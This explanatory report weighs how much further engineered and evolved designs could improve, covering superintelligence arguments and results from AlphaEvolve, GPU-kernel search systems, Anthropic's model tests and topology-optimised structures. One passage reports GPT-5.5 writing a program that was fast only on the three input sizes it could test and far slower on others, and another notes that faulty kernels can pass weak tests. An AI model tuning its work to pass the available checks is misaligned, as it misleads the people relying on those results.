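Human experts had already closed most of this gap before Leiserson and colleagues began. Intel's library of mathematical routines did the multiplication in 0.41 seconds, and Schardl later found that it takes about 0.30 when a program calls it repeatedly. Matrix multiplication on this machine could therefore be made only about 1.8 times faster. The factor of 60,000 compares a simple program with an expert one, both written by people.

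A superintelligence would find little to improve in the few routines that specialists have spent years on, unless it changed the method or the machine. But most software is more like the simple program than like Intel's library. A designer able to give every routine that much attention could bring them all up to the standard of the best without discovering anything new.

The gap also reopens whenever the hardware changes. On a newer machine with 48 cores, Schardl's compiler-optimised program reached only 3.6% of the maximum speed, while a version with hand-picked vector instructions reached 58%. Another of Schardl's designs fetched data from the fastest cache half as often but ran slower, because all its extra rearranging of data had to pass through one part of the processor core. The newer program was faster than Intel's library on all 48 cores but slower on 24.

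Few programs can be sped up as much as matrix multiplication, which is pure arithmetic that divides neatly among cores. A program that waits for a disk or a user would hardly benefit. Leiserson told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that most applications would not see an improvement of this size. According to his paper, the gains from better software will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and will diminish.

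### Why engineers stop early

Leiserson opens his course by asking students what matters more than speed when people write software. In one recorded lecture the first two answers were deadlines and cost, and Leiserson agreed. Chen's list for the same course includes correctness, security, clarity and ease of maintenance. He compares speed to a currency because programmers can trade it for these other qualities.

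The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for accepting the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Satisficing is often sensible. If a company rents a suitable computer for $2 an hour, one run of the six-hour Python program costs about $12. An engineer at $100 an hour who spends two days speeding it up costs $1,600. The work pays for itself only after more than 130 runs, and most programs of this kind are run only a few times.

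The waste builds up because engineers reuse one another's good-enough work. MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* gives the example of a programmer who needs software to recognise only "yes" and "no" but adapts a program that recognises thousands of words. If each such shortcut is 80% as efficient as a custom solution, a stack of twenty is nearly 100 times less efficient. Because the loss is spread across all the layers, no programmer could remove it by improving only their own.

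Companies do invest in speed where it is worth more. Computer scientist Emery Berger, writing for SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architecture, notes that JavaScript was once as slow as its rivals. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla then put what he guesses were millions of hours into making it fast, because every web browser depends on it. Python never received comparable attention, and it is also harder to speed up because so much existing code relies on its internals.

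Cheap AI labour would change this calculation. If an agent took the same 16 hours and cost $22.50 an hour, as Claude agents did in the research project described earlier, the faster matrix program would pay for itself after about 30 runs instead of 140. Cheap labour would also weaken the case for code that is easy to maintain. Hand-picked vector instructions tie a program to one kind of processor, but this is a much smaller drawback if a machine, rather than a person, can rewrite the program for the next one overnight. Security and correctness would matter as much as before, though, and a designer in a hurry could easily sacrifice both.

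### Large gains where few people have tried

If engineers stop improving a design when further work isn't worth the effort, the designs with the most room for improvement should be those that nobody has worked on much. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used this idea to argue against expecting sudden leaps in technology in a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky.

Christiano's example was the board game Go. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the champion Lee Sedol, years before many experts had expected. Christiano estimated that Go programs had previously improved by about 200 rating points a year. AlphaGo's successors ended about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, or sixteen years of progress at the old rate in about five years. He first put the lead over the old trend at about five years, after allowing for more powerful hardware, and raised it to about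 ten while checking the figures. But he thought the jump was possible only because so few people had worked on Go before. In his view, important technologies attract investment, which uses up the easy gains and makes progress smoother. Computers, aeroplanes, cars and solar panels all improved in this way.

Yudkowsky replied that Christiano was describing industries, while his own argument was about single inventions. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was not a small improvement to a large transport business. World output grows smoothly because it adds up many separate activities, so it would not show when one invention starts to work. A design that is 95% of the way to a self-replicating organism does not have 95% of the effect, or even 10%. Yudkowsky also doubted that investors foresee such inventions, since financial markets had just swung over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property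 company, weeks after he had read about them.

Christiano answered that the Wright brothers' aeroplane had little effect until other people had made it much better, and by then aviation had become an industry. He accepted the atomic bomb as the nearest thing to an exception, though the country that built it accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. Yudkowsky said he expected advanced AI to be unlike any of these technologies, so past technologies can't settle their disagreement.

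Christiano's rule partly supports the claim about fine-grained engineering. Almost every bracket, valve and subroutine has had little work put into it, so a designer with unlimited attention should find large gains in many of them. But people usually neglect a part because improving it would bring little benefit. The parts that determine what a turbine or a processor can do have already had thousands of expert-years of work, so by the same rule they should have less room for improvement. Yudkowsky's argument depends on finding something both neglected and important. His example of a self-replicating machine qualifies, since no large industry is trying to build one.

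### Natural selection as a rival designer

Human design can also be compared with natural selection, which has been improving living things for billions of years. Human engineers have beaten it at many tasks within a few centuries. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that this was possible because natural selection is a poor designer, and they give three reasons why.

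It is slow. A new mutation that gives its carriers a 3% advantage in reproduction is unusually valuable, yet it takes hundreds of generations to spread through a population. The standard approximation is

2 ln N ÷ s

where N is the size of the population and s the advantage. For 100,000 individuals it gives 768 generations, and there is only about a 6% chance that the mutation spreads at all, since most new mutations die out by accident. For a million individuals it gives 921. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 2,763, the result for an advantage of 1%.)

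Natural selection also has to start from what already exists. In fish, the nerve that became the giraffe's laryngeal nerve ran directly from the brain to the gills, passing close to the heart. As giraffes' ancestors evolved longer necks, the nerve stretched. It is now about fifteen feet long because it runs down the neck, round the main artery and back up to the throat, a detour that an engineer would have avoided by rerouting it.

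The third handicap is that selection is poor at producing changes that help only in combination. Suppose five genes are useful only together, and each is present in 10% of the population. Only one individual in 100,000 has all five, and its offspring will probably lose the combination. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to explain why freely rotating wheels, which people can easily design, seem to have evolved only three times, all at the molecular scale.

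Yudkowsky and Soares think the same limits explain why bodies consist largely of protein. A protein is a chain with strong links, but it folds into shape mainly through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. These weak forces make it easier for a small mutation to produce a slightly different protein that still works. A stiffer material would have been stronger but harder to improve through random mutation. The two consider bone and wood special cases that took a very long time to evolve.

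The evidence for how far engineers have overtaken evolution is mostly anecdotal. AI Impacts began a project to collect it systematically, *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019). The researchers listed about thirty tasks that organisms perform and engineers have attempted, including flying, jumping, pumping blood, detecting sound, sticking to surfaces and storing energy. For each task, they planned to record how long engineers took to reach half of nature's best performance, to match it and to double it, whether progress sped up near that point, and how much energy or mass the first successful machines needed. The project's page has no results, so it does not yet show a general pattern.

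Extracting energy from sunlight, one of the listed tasks, shows why it is difficult to compare evolved designs with engineered ones. A crop stores about 1% of the sunlight that falls on its field, while a good solar panel turns more than 20% into electricity. But the crop also builds itself from air, water and soil, repairs damage and makes seeds, while the panel has to be made in a factory. Similarly, a cargo aircraft carries far more than any bird, but it can't feed itself or reproduce. Living things have to meet all of these requirements at once, so judging them by speed or cargo alone makes their designs look further from the physical limits than they are.

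### The case that biology is already efficient

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argues that evolution did not leave enormous room for improvement in the brain. In *Brain Efficiency* he compares the brain with physical limits on energy, space and speed, and considers how few steps and examples it needs to learn. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, which reports the outcome of a competition to check his work, sums up his main claim: physics allows no design that beats the brain on speed, energy efficiency or memory bandwidth without doing worse on another of the three. If so, an AI that matched the brain would have used up most of the possible gains in hardware and could not improve itself very quickly from there.

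His claim conflicts with an estimate by Yudkowsky that the brain uses about a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. A rough calculation shows what they disagree about. The brain runs on about 20 watts. If its 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, each pass on about one signal a second, then every signal costs

20 ÷ 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules

which is about 70 million times Landauer's limit. Cannell objects that erasing a bit is the wrong comparison. A synapse multiplies an incoming signal by its own strength and adds the result to others, which takes far more energy than flipping a switch. He also argues that moving signals along the brain's wiring uses more energy than the computing itself.

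*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that Cannell's analysis of energy is flawed. Other critics point out that neurons move thousands of ions and chemical messenger molecules to send a single signal, and say he never explains why a good design would need so many. His argument about wiring is also open to doubt, because Landauer's limit applies to erasing information and sets no minimum energy per millimetre for moving it. Light in an optical fibre loses only about 5% of its energy in a kilometre. Biological wiring may be close to the best that salt water and fatty membranes permit, but that limit applies only to those materials.

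Nvidia's B200, a leading AI chip of 2024, draws about 1,000 watts and at its rated peak performs about 10¹⁵ multiply-and-add operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so each operation takes about 10⁻¹² joules. That is about five times the energy the brain uses per synaptic signal, and the chip uses several times less energy per operation on less precise numbers. If a synaptic signal does about as much computation as one such operation, human engineers have almost matched the brain's energy efficiency. Their chips still improve with each generation, and nothing so far suggests that the brain's efficiency is a limit.

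In a 2021 discussion, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether humans became intelligent mainly through larger brains or through better-organised ones. Christiano pointed out that birds are clever for the little energy their brains use. If evolution has made bird brains more energy-efficient than primate brains, then primate brains can't be the most efficient possible.

Cannell's case is stronger for cells, which he also considers close to optimal. A ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins, uses about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules to add each amino acid, the energy of about four molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel. Choosing one of twenty amino acids takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, for which Landauer's limit at body temperature is 1.3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The ribosome therefore uses only about 26 times the minimum, while a logic gate uses about 35,000 times. This comparison covers only the energy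 of copying information, and a protein built with very little energy can still be a weak material.

Even if the human brain is energy-efficient, a superhuman engineer could still be possible. One gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, could run 50 million systems that each needed 20 watts. Cannell's article also leaves out software efficiency, which he defines as how well a brain's learned abilities suit the tasks that matter, so a brain could use minimal energy for every signal and still overlook a design problem such as buckling.

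### Can AI repeat what humans did to evolution?

Yudkowsky and Soares infer from the success of human engineers that AI will surpass human technology by a similar margin. The comparison shows that a long and successful search can miss huge improvements, but it is much weaker evidence of how far AI will surpass human technology.

Unlike evolution, human engineers can plan ahead, start again from nothing and change five parts of a design at once. A superintelligence would do these things faster and with more parts in mind, but it would not be the first designer able to plan. People still suffer from milder forms of evolution's handicaps. New processors have to run old software, railways keep nineteenth-century track widths, and no engineer understands a whole aircraft well enough to redesign every part together. A machine that could overcome these problems would have a real advantage, but we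 cannot infer from the history of evolution whether it would be a factor of two or a factor of a thousand.

The second step also starts closer to some of the limits. A turbine that already reaches 64% efficiency, out of a possible 85%, cannot improve a hundredfold, however much better it is than muscle. Progress in transport or computing might continue by switching to another kind of machine, as happened when aeroplanes replaced flapping wings. But the success of one switch does not show that the next machine is possible, so each switch needs its own argument.

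Besides their own thinking, human engineers relied on coal and oil, furnaces hotter than any animal could survive, and lessons from generations of failed designs. A superintelligence would start with the records of this work, which is a large advantage, but it might still need new experience of its own to make as much progress again.

Living things are better evidence of room for improvement where they still outperform human designs. Yudkowsky and Soares point to algae, microscopic solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day. They also cite a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that every book ever written, about 10¹⁵ bits, would fit in a speck of dust at 100 atoms per bit. He knew the estimate was conservative because DNA uses only about 50 atoms per bit. A modern 2-terabyte memory card is much larger than Feynman's speck and holds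 1/57 as much.

Algae prove that self-copying factories are possible, so human manufacturing has at least enough room for improvement to match them. Even that would transform the economy if engineers could make such factories produce whatever they wanted. The claim that engineers could go further, for example with the diamond machinery that Eric Drexler has proposed, needs a separate argument from physics and chemistry. Algae are no evidence that anyone could design a self-copying factory quickly, because evolution took billions of years of trial and error to produce them.

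## What has automated search achieved in software and algorithms?

Software suits automated search better than almost any other product of engineering, because a candidate program uses no material and a computer can run and time it immediately. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) describes a system for an Apple laptop chip that compiles, runs and checks a candidate in under a second. Such a system could score about six million programs in the ten weeks that a fatigue test on a metal part takes.

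The scores are also unusually reliable. A timer measures the program itself, on the kind of machine that will run it, whereas the bending formula for the aluminium bracket ignored buckling. A faster program can be copied for free, so everyone who runs it can benefit the same day. If extra design effort produces large gains anywhere, they should appear first in software.

### Earlier systems

Since the 1980s, programmers have built "superoptimisers", which search for the fastest version of a short piece of code. Google DeepMind later applied the methods behind its game-playing programs to the same kind of problem. Its AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search for ways to multiply matrices as a game. AlphaDev (2023) built sorting routines one processor instruction at a time, and these became part of a standard library for the C++ language. The routines were up to 70% faster on short lists, but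 only about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items.

Both systems were specialised. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, notes in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) that DeepMind never managed to extend AlphaTensor beyond matrix multiplication. FunSearch (2023) was more general because a language model wrote its candidate programs, but it could rewrite only one function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of attempts. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, revises files of several hundred lines and usually needs only thousands of attempts, a drop that Davis called remarkable and unexpected.

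### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program with the changeable parts marked, and an evaluator, which may give several scores. The starting program has to be complete, but it can be crude. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
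2. It combines these programs, their scores and any background material into a prompt.
3. A language model writes a change to the parent, as a list of passages to find and the new code to put in their place.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it. Easy tests come first, so that poor candidates drop out cheaply. A promising one may use 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines.
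5. If the new program does well, it enters the database with its scores and can become a parent in a later round.

AlphaEvolve's database keeps the top-scoring programs along with other good programs that work in different ways, and it lets several populations develop separately. If it kept only the top scorers, it would soon fill with near-copies of one program. A small, fast model writes most of the candidates, and a larger model occasionally produces a better one.

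*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. These mutations are far from random, because the model was trained on a great deal of existing code. The model can also change several parts of a program together, which natural selection does badly.

Novikov and colleagues tested how much each component matters by removing it. Results on matrix multiplication got worse when every prompt started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes, when the prompt left out background material, or when the small model worked alone.

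People still do a lot of the work in automated search. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which goals, constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. Davis complained that DeepMind had not published how much human time and computing its results took, or how many attempts failed, figures that are needed to calculate what AlphaEvolve's improvements cost.

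### A small share of a very large bill

One of AlphaEvolve's first uses was to assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory while half its processor cores are idle can't accept more jobs, so the idle cores go to waste. Google's scheduler ranks the machines that could take a job, and AlphaEvolve found a new formula for the ranking:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

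Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, while a machine with 4 cores and 64 gigabytes free scores about −4.9. The job goes to the first machine, because the second would be left with plenty of memory and few cores to use it.

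The formula is short enough that a person could have found it, but apparently nobody had. Google tried it in a simulator, checked it on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and then installed it everywhere. Compared with the previous formula, it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, which would be equivalent to 7,000 machines in a fleet of a million.

In a second project, AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a specialised chip. This kernel multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's main language model, and has to divide them into tiles of a suitable size. AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing the tiles made the kernel 23% faster on average than it was with the rule Google's experts had written. The researchers kept half of the matrix shapes out of the search to test whether the rule worked generally. Novikov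 and colleagues report that the search took days instead of several months of engineering, although Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the human effort as weeks.

The faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of that time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that 5%. The gain from any single improvement, however brilliant, is limited in this way, so a designer who wants to make a large system much faster has to improve most of its parts. This makes it valuable to be able to work on many details with little effort.

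AlphaEvolve also sped up a GPU implementation of FlashAttention, a kernel widely used in language models, by 32% for one model. A GPU is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. AlphaEvolve started from code that a compiler had already optimised, in a form that engineers don't normally edit by hand. It also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that design software used later in the process found the same saving independently.

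### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The school method needs 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using his method twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4 × 4 case. AlphaTensor got down to 47 in 2022, but only for arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve found its method by improving a program that searches for such methods, in 15 successive changes.

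Mathematicians soon objected that 48 was not a record. Shmuel Winograd had published a method with 48 multiplications in 1968, a year before Strassen, and the mathematics blog cp4space (2022) had drawn attention to it well before AlphaEvolve existed. Winograd's trick is to replace two products with one:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The last two products involve only one matrix each, so the same values can be reused across a whole row or column of the answer. MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* shows that the 4 × 4 case takes 8 multiplications within the first matrix, 8 within the second and 32 that mix the two, for a total of 48. Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46 in 1970.

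The objection is correct for ordinary numbers, and Novikov and colleagues concede in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications exist. But Winograd's trick works only if the entries commute, meaning that ab always equals ba, which isn't true of matrices. Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's never swap the order of a product, so the 16 entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, and a program can use the same method again to multiply the blocks. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the program applies the method at six levels, so AlphaEvolve's method needs (48/49)⁶ as many multiplications as Strassen's, or about 12% fewer.

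That saving probably has little practical value. Before any simplification, AlphaEvolve's method needs 1,264 additions, against 318 for Strassen's. According to MaplePrimes, the ordinary method, with well-organised memory access, is usually fastest in practice. Davis pointed out that AlphaEvolve's method also multiplies complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones, and each complex multiplication takes three real multiplications.

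Outsiders removed this last drawback within about a month. Dumas (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, gave a version that works in any number system that allows division by two. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic's *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 multiplications* (2026) gave a version with better numerical accuracy. Nobody knows whether 48 is the minimum, and Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* poses finding a method with 47 multiplications as an open problem.

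### What Google added in 2026, and what others have checked

A year after the announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed further uses, including one in Spanner, a database that Google runs across many data centres. Spanner collects new data in sorted files and later merges them, so it writes the same data to storage more than once. Engineers call the number of bytes written for each byte a user saves "write amplification". AlphaEvolve changed the rules for when to merge files and reduced write amplification by 20%, which would, for example, take it from ten bytes to eight.

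AlphaEvolve also found better rules for deciding what to discard from a full cache. The search took two days, whereas earlier rules took people months of concerted effort. Google DeepMind does not say how much better the new rules are, so only design time can be compared. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called a circuit that AlphaEvolve proposed for the next generation of TPUs counterintuitive yet efficient, but did not say how much area or power it saves.

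Customers reported larger gains. FM Logistic, a transport company, improved its routing efficiency by 10.4% over solutions it had already heavily optimised. A gain that large is surprising, because travelling salesman programs can get within a few hundredths of a per cent of the shortest route. The company's problem may include constraints that those programs ignore, or its earlier routes may have been further from the best than it thought.

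Outsiders have verified the mathematics much more thoroughly than the engineering. DeepMind published its constructions, which a computer can check exactly. The MaplePrimes author wrote worksheets that confirm the 48-multiplication method and its operation count, and a catalogue at the University of Lille credits AlphaEvolve with the original algorithm. But the figures for scheduling, Gemini, Spanner and the TPUs come from Google's own measurements of private systems, and I know of no independent audit.

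*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. This is independent evidence that the general method works without Google's private code, though such a system may still depend on people having shown that a better answer exists.

### GPU kernels against expert code

GPU kernels are a good test of automated search because the best human versions are public and specialists have worked hard on them. Kernels are also difficult to write because an engineer has to decide how to divide the work among thousands of threads, when to fetch data and which level of memory to keep it in, and these choices affect one another.

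Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *K-Search*, tested their system on four kernels from FlashInfer, a library that engineers have highly optimised for running language models. Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues (2026), in *KernelFoundry*, worked mainly on Intel chips and compared their kernels with PyTorch, the standard software for machine learning, and with oneDNN, Intel's library of expert code. Gallego gave three language models ten scientific programs and measured how much the models improved on the supplied versions.

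| Test | Hardware | Baseline | Search budget | Speed relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Search, four kernels | NVIDIA H100 and B200 | FlashInfer expert code | 120 candidates | 0.44 to 0.76 |
| K-Search, contest problem | NVIDIA H100 | best contest entry | 300 candidates | 1.04 |
| KernelFoundry, 20 tasks | Intel GPU | PyTorch | 40 rounds | 2.1 (geometric mean) |
| KernelFoundry, five operations | Intel GPU | oneDNN expert code | – | 0.35 to 1.79 |
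| Metal-Sci, ten tasks | Apple M1 Pro | supplied program | 10 to 25 rounds | 1.00 to 10.7 |

K-Search's kernels averaged 56% of the speed of FlashInfer's expert-written kernels and rarely beat them. Two rival systems given the same budget and language model averaged only about 26%, so K-Search was a large advance on earlier automated methods.

The contest problem was a component of AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules. K-Search's kernel took 1,030 microseconds, compared with 1,074 for the leading entry. The contest had closed, so Cao and colleagues timed their kernel on their own machine with the official test program. Slight differences between the machines could account for part of the 4% gap.

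On a larger set of 111 tasks, KernelFoundry's arithmetic mean speed-up over PyTorch was 2.32, but the geometric mean, which a few very large speed-ups affect less, was only 1.38. About 29% of the tasks showed no gain. Wiedemann and colleagues had first removed flawed tasks, because a faulty kernel that passes weak tests can appear up to 50 times faster than it is.

Some of the gains also failed to carry over to new cases. In Gallego's study, GPT-5.5 rewrote a program for Fourier transforms, which split data into waves of different frequencies. The new program was 2.95 times faster on the three input sizes the model could test, but it ran at less than a quarter of the original's speed on a larger size the model had not seen. The model had written fast routines for the three known sizes and a very slow one for all other sizes.

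Automated search has a clearer advantage when engineers need code for many different chips. Wiedemann and colleagues optimised 20 kernels separately for two Intel GPUs, then ran each set on the other GPU. On each chip, 70% of the kernels optimised for it outperformed their counterparts optimised for the other. Each kernel cost about $5.70 to generate, so engineers could afford to retune even minor routines for each chip.

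A faster kernel may speed up the whole program only slightly. KernelFoundry made one operation in the language model Llama 3.2 run 7.9 times faster within ten rounds, but this cut the time for a pass through the model by only 8%.

### Anthropic's tests of its own models

Anthropic gives its new models a program that trains a small language model and asks them to speed up the program. The models reached about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times the original speed.

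The rise from 3 to 52 in eleven months is large, but the comparison with people is limited because it measures what a person can do in a working day rather than what a specialist could achieve in a month. The original program clearly contained a lot of waste, much like the simple matrix program that experts made tens of thousands of times faster. A fairer test would compare the models with the fastest version anyone has written.

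Anthropic's hiring test for performance engineers asked applicants to speed up a program for a simulated chip, at first in four hours and later in two. The score was the number of clock cycles the program took. Tristan Hume, who designed the test, reported in January 2026 that Claude Opus 4 had beaten most applicants and that Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best of them within the time limit. In the two-hour version, the starting program took 18,532 cycles. Opus 4.5 reduced this to 1,790 in a casual session, about equal to the best human result in two hours, and to 1,579 after two hours in a system that let it use more computing.

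People without a time limit did better. According to Anthropic, the best human solution ran substantially faster than anything Claude had produced, though the company didn't publish the number. Claude's advantage at that time was that it produced excellent work in two hours, less time than the best human solution took. Opus 4.5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, so the human lead may have shrunk or disappeared since.

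### Do gains shrink where experts have worked hard?

Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 mathematical problems, many of them about finding the best arrangement of points, shapes or numbers. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. The nine improvements that their paper illustrates with figures range from about 0.0005% to about 1.5%. In the best-known case, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, where the previous record was 592. Some of the old answers may have been almost optimal already, but this one may not have been, since the best proven upper limit is 868.

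The oneDNN comparison shows the same pattern within one library. Matrix multiplication has received more attention than almost any other operation, and KernelFoundry's version ran at only 35% of the expert version's speed. KernelFoundry was 1.79 and 1.70 times as fast as the expert versions on two less common operations, but people had supplied a working program to start from in one case and suggested the main idea in the other. Without such help, it was faster only at adding up numbers, by 10%.

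Gallego's results suggest that a program's distance from the physical limit affects how much faster a model can make it at least as much as past effort does. He scored programs against the most that the chip's memory or arithmetic units could deliver. Three of the ten started above 78% of that limit, and no model made any of them more than 1.26 times faster. The 10.7-fold gain came on a program that started at only a few per cent of the chip's peak speed. Expert work usually brings a program closer to its limit, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

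AlphaEvolve's gains of 23% over an expert rule and 32% over compiler-optimised code are exceptions. Both concerned particular chips and particular shapes of data, which change every few years, so experts have little time to catch up. Google also chose which results to publish, so they can show that well-studied code can sometimes still be improved, but not how often.

Automated search can already improve ordinary code a great deal, but it has not yet improved the code that experts care about most by a similar amount. The small gains there don't prove that large ones are impossible, because today's systems may have missed them.

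### What a larger search buys

More search helped in all of these studies, but usually with diminishing returns. On 20 tasks, KernelFoundry's kernels ran 1.66 times as fast as PyTorch's (geometric mean) after 10 rounds, 1.83 times after 20 and 2.12 times after 40, although the last figure includes some extra tuning of numerical settings. Four times as much search made the kernels about 28% faster. If that trend continued, a thousand times as much search would make them about 3.4 times as fast as they were after 10 rounds, if the chip allowed it. In Anthropic's hiring test, raising Opus 4.5's time from 2 hours to 11.5 hours cut the cycle count by only 6%, from 1,579 to 1,487.

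Averages don't show how individual searches progress. On one of Gallego's tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's program ran at 2% to 4% of the chip's peak speed for five rounds. The model then rewrote the program to give the compiler the problem size in advance, and the smallest case immediately ran eight times faster. On another task, it made no progress from round 3 to round 22, then improved in round 23. A search that has stopped improving may therefore have reached the limit or may not have found the right idea yet, and an observer can't easily tell which.

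Better search methods often improved results more than larger search budgets did. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, needed 40 rounds to reach a speed-up of 1.78, only slightly more than KernelFoundry achieved in 10 rounds. On the protein kernel, K-Search found a faster solution with 300 candidates than a rival system did with 25,600.

K-Search gets more from each candidate by choosing a strategy separately from writing the code for it. A language model keeps a tree of possible strategies, each with an estimate of how promising it is. It writes several versions of the code for each strategy it tries, and abandons the strategy only after a fixed number of versions in a row bring no improvement (seven in the FlashInfer tests). Earlier systems could discard a sound strategy because the first attempt contained a typing error. They also struggled with improvements that need several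 steps, such as rearranging data in memory before processing it in groups, because the first step alone may bring no gain.

Better language models help for a similar reason. FunSearch did not benefit from larger models, but AlphaEvolve did, and the increase from 3 to 52 on Anthropic's training task came with a succession of new models. Anthropic may also have improved the tools around them, so the models may not account for the whole increase. Still, quadrupling the budget rarely produced a comparable gain in these studies. If a superintelligence transforms software, better choices about what to try will probably contribute more than a larger number of attempts.

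## What has automated search achieved in physical design?

A computer can test a program by running and timing it, but testing a wing design requires building the wing or simulating it. Building takes months or years, so automated design of physical things depends mostly on simulation, and many of the reported gains have been shown only in simulation.

Engineers have used automated search for decades. Around 2000, Kelly Senecal at the University of Wisconsin–Madison designed a diesel engine with a genetic algorithm, a program that keeps the best of a population of designs and makes new ones by mixing and mutating them. In a computer model, the engine emitted a third as much nitric oxide and half as much soot as the best available engines, and used 15% less fuel, according to the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology. Designers who concentrated on reducing one of these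 three had usually increased another.

In 2006, NASA launched three small Space Technology 5 satellites with antennas whose shapes a genetic algorithm had found. The antennas looked like bent paperclips. In NASA's tests, a pair of them reached 93% efficiency, against 38% for a pair of conventional helical antennas. The problem suited automated search unusually well because engineers can accurately simulate a few centimetres of wire, and a technician can bend it into almost any shape.

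### Topology optimisation

Structures are harder, because a useful design may have millions of parts that all affect one another. Even the aluminium bracket's 200 squares allowed far too many patterns to try one by one. Topology optimisation, a method from 1988, lets every square be partly metal, with a density ρ anywhere between 0 and 1, so that the design can change smoothly and a program can follow the gradient. The program then works in a loop:

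1. It spreads the permitted amount of metal evenly over the whole space.
2. It calculates how far the structure bends under its loads, by solving the equation Ku = F, where F is the loads, u the movement of every point and K the stiffness of all the elements together.
3. It works out how much stiffer the whole structure would become if each element were slightly denser.
4. It moves metal from the elements where it does least to those where it does most, and returns to step 2.

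This could easily produce a half-dense foam that no factory can make. The program therefore penalises intermediate densities by setting the stiffness of each element to

E = E_void + ρᵖ (E_solid − E_void)

where E_solid is the stiffness of the metal, E_void is a tiny number that stands for empty space, and p is usually 3. An element of density ½ then uses half the metal but provides only an eighth of the stiffness. It pays to make some elements solid and empty the others, so after a few hundred rounds a clear shape emerges.

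Car and aircraft makers have used the method on single components for years. In *Giga-voxel computational morphogenesis for structural design* (2017), Niels Aage and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark extended it to the whole inside of an airliner's wing. They divided the wing into 1.1 billion small blocks, or voxels, over a hundred times as many as in any earlier work. The calculation ran on 8,000 processors for several days, according to Cosmos' *Looking to improve aeroplanes, computer designs bird wing*. The resulting design has details from tens of metres down to millimetres and resembles the bone inside a bird's beak.

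Aage and colleagues estimate that the wing, which exists only as a calculation, would be 2% to 5% lighter than the wings in use and would save each aircraft 40 to 200 tonnes of fuel a year. This illustrates Armstrong's point that bits do not measure benefit. The search found an extraordinarily rare pattern among some 2^1,100,000,000 patterns of metal and air, but the resulting wing weighs only slightly less than the wings human engineers had designed. Manufacturers had already spent decades removing weight, because airlines pay for every kilogram they carry.

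### A bridge girder that people could simplify

The same method produced a larger improvement in a suspension bridge. The steel girders that carry the road on these bridges have had roughly the same design since the 1950s, a hollow box with flat cross-walls every four or five metres. In *Closing the gap towards super-long suspension bridges using computational morphogenesis*, Baandrup, Sigmund and colleagues (2020) redesigned the girder of Turkey's Osman Gazi Bridge, whose main span is 1,550 metres. They searched for the stiffest interior possible with a given amount of steel. The model had 2.1 billion elements, and the computation took up to 85 hours on 16,000 processor cores.

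The search replaced the flat cross-walls with curved panels that carry the weight of the traffic directly to the cables, whereas the old design carries it along a zigzag path. The result would be too expensive to weld, so Baandrup and colleagues copied only its main features. Their simplified girder has six cross-walls in each 25-metre section instead of five. Four of the six are curved, and the girder has some extra panels near the cables.

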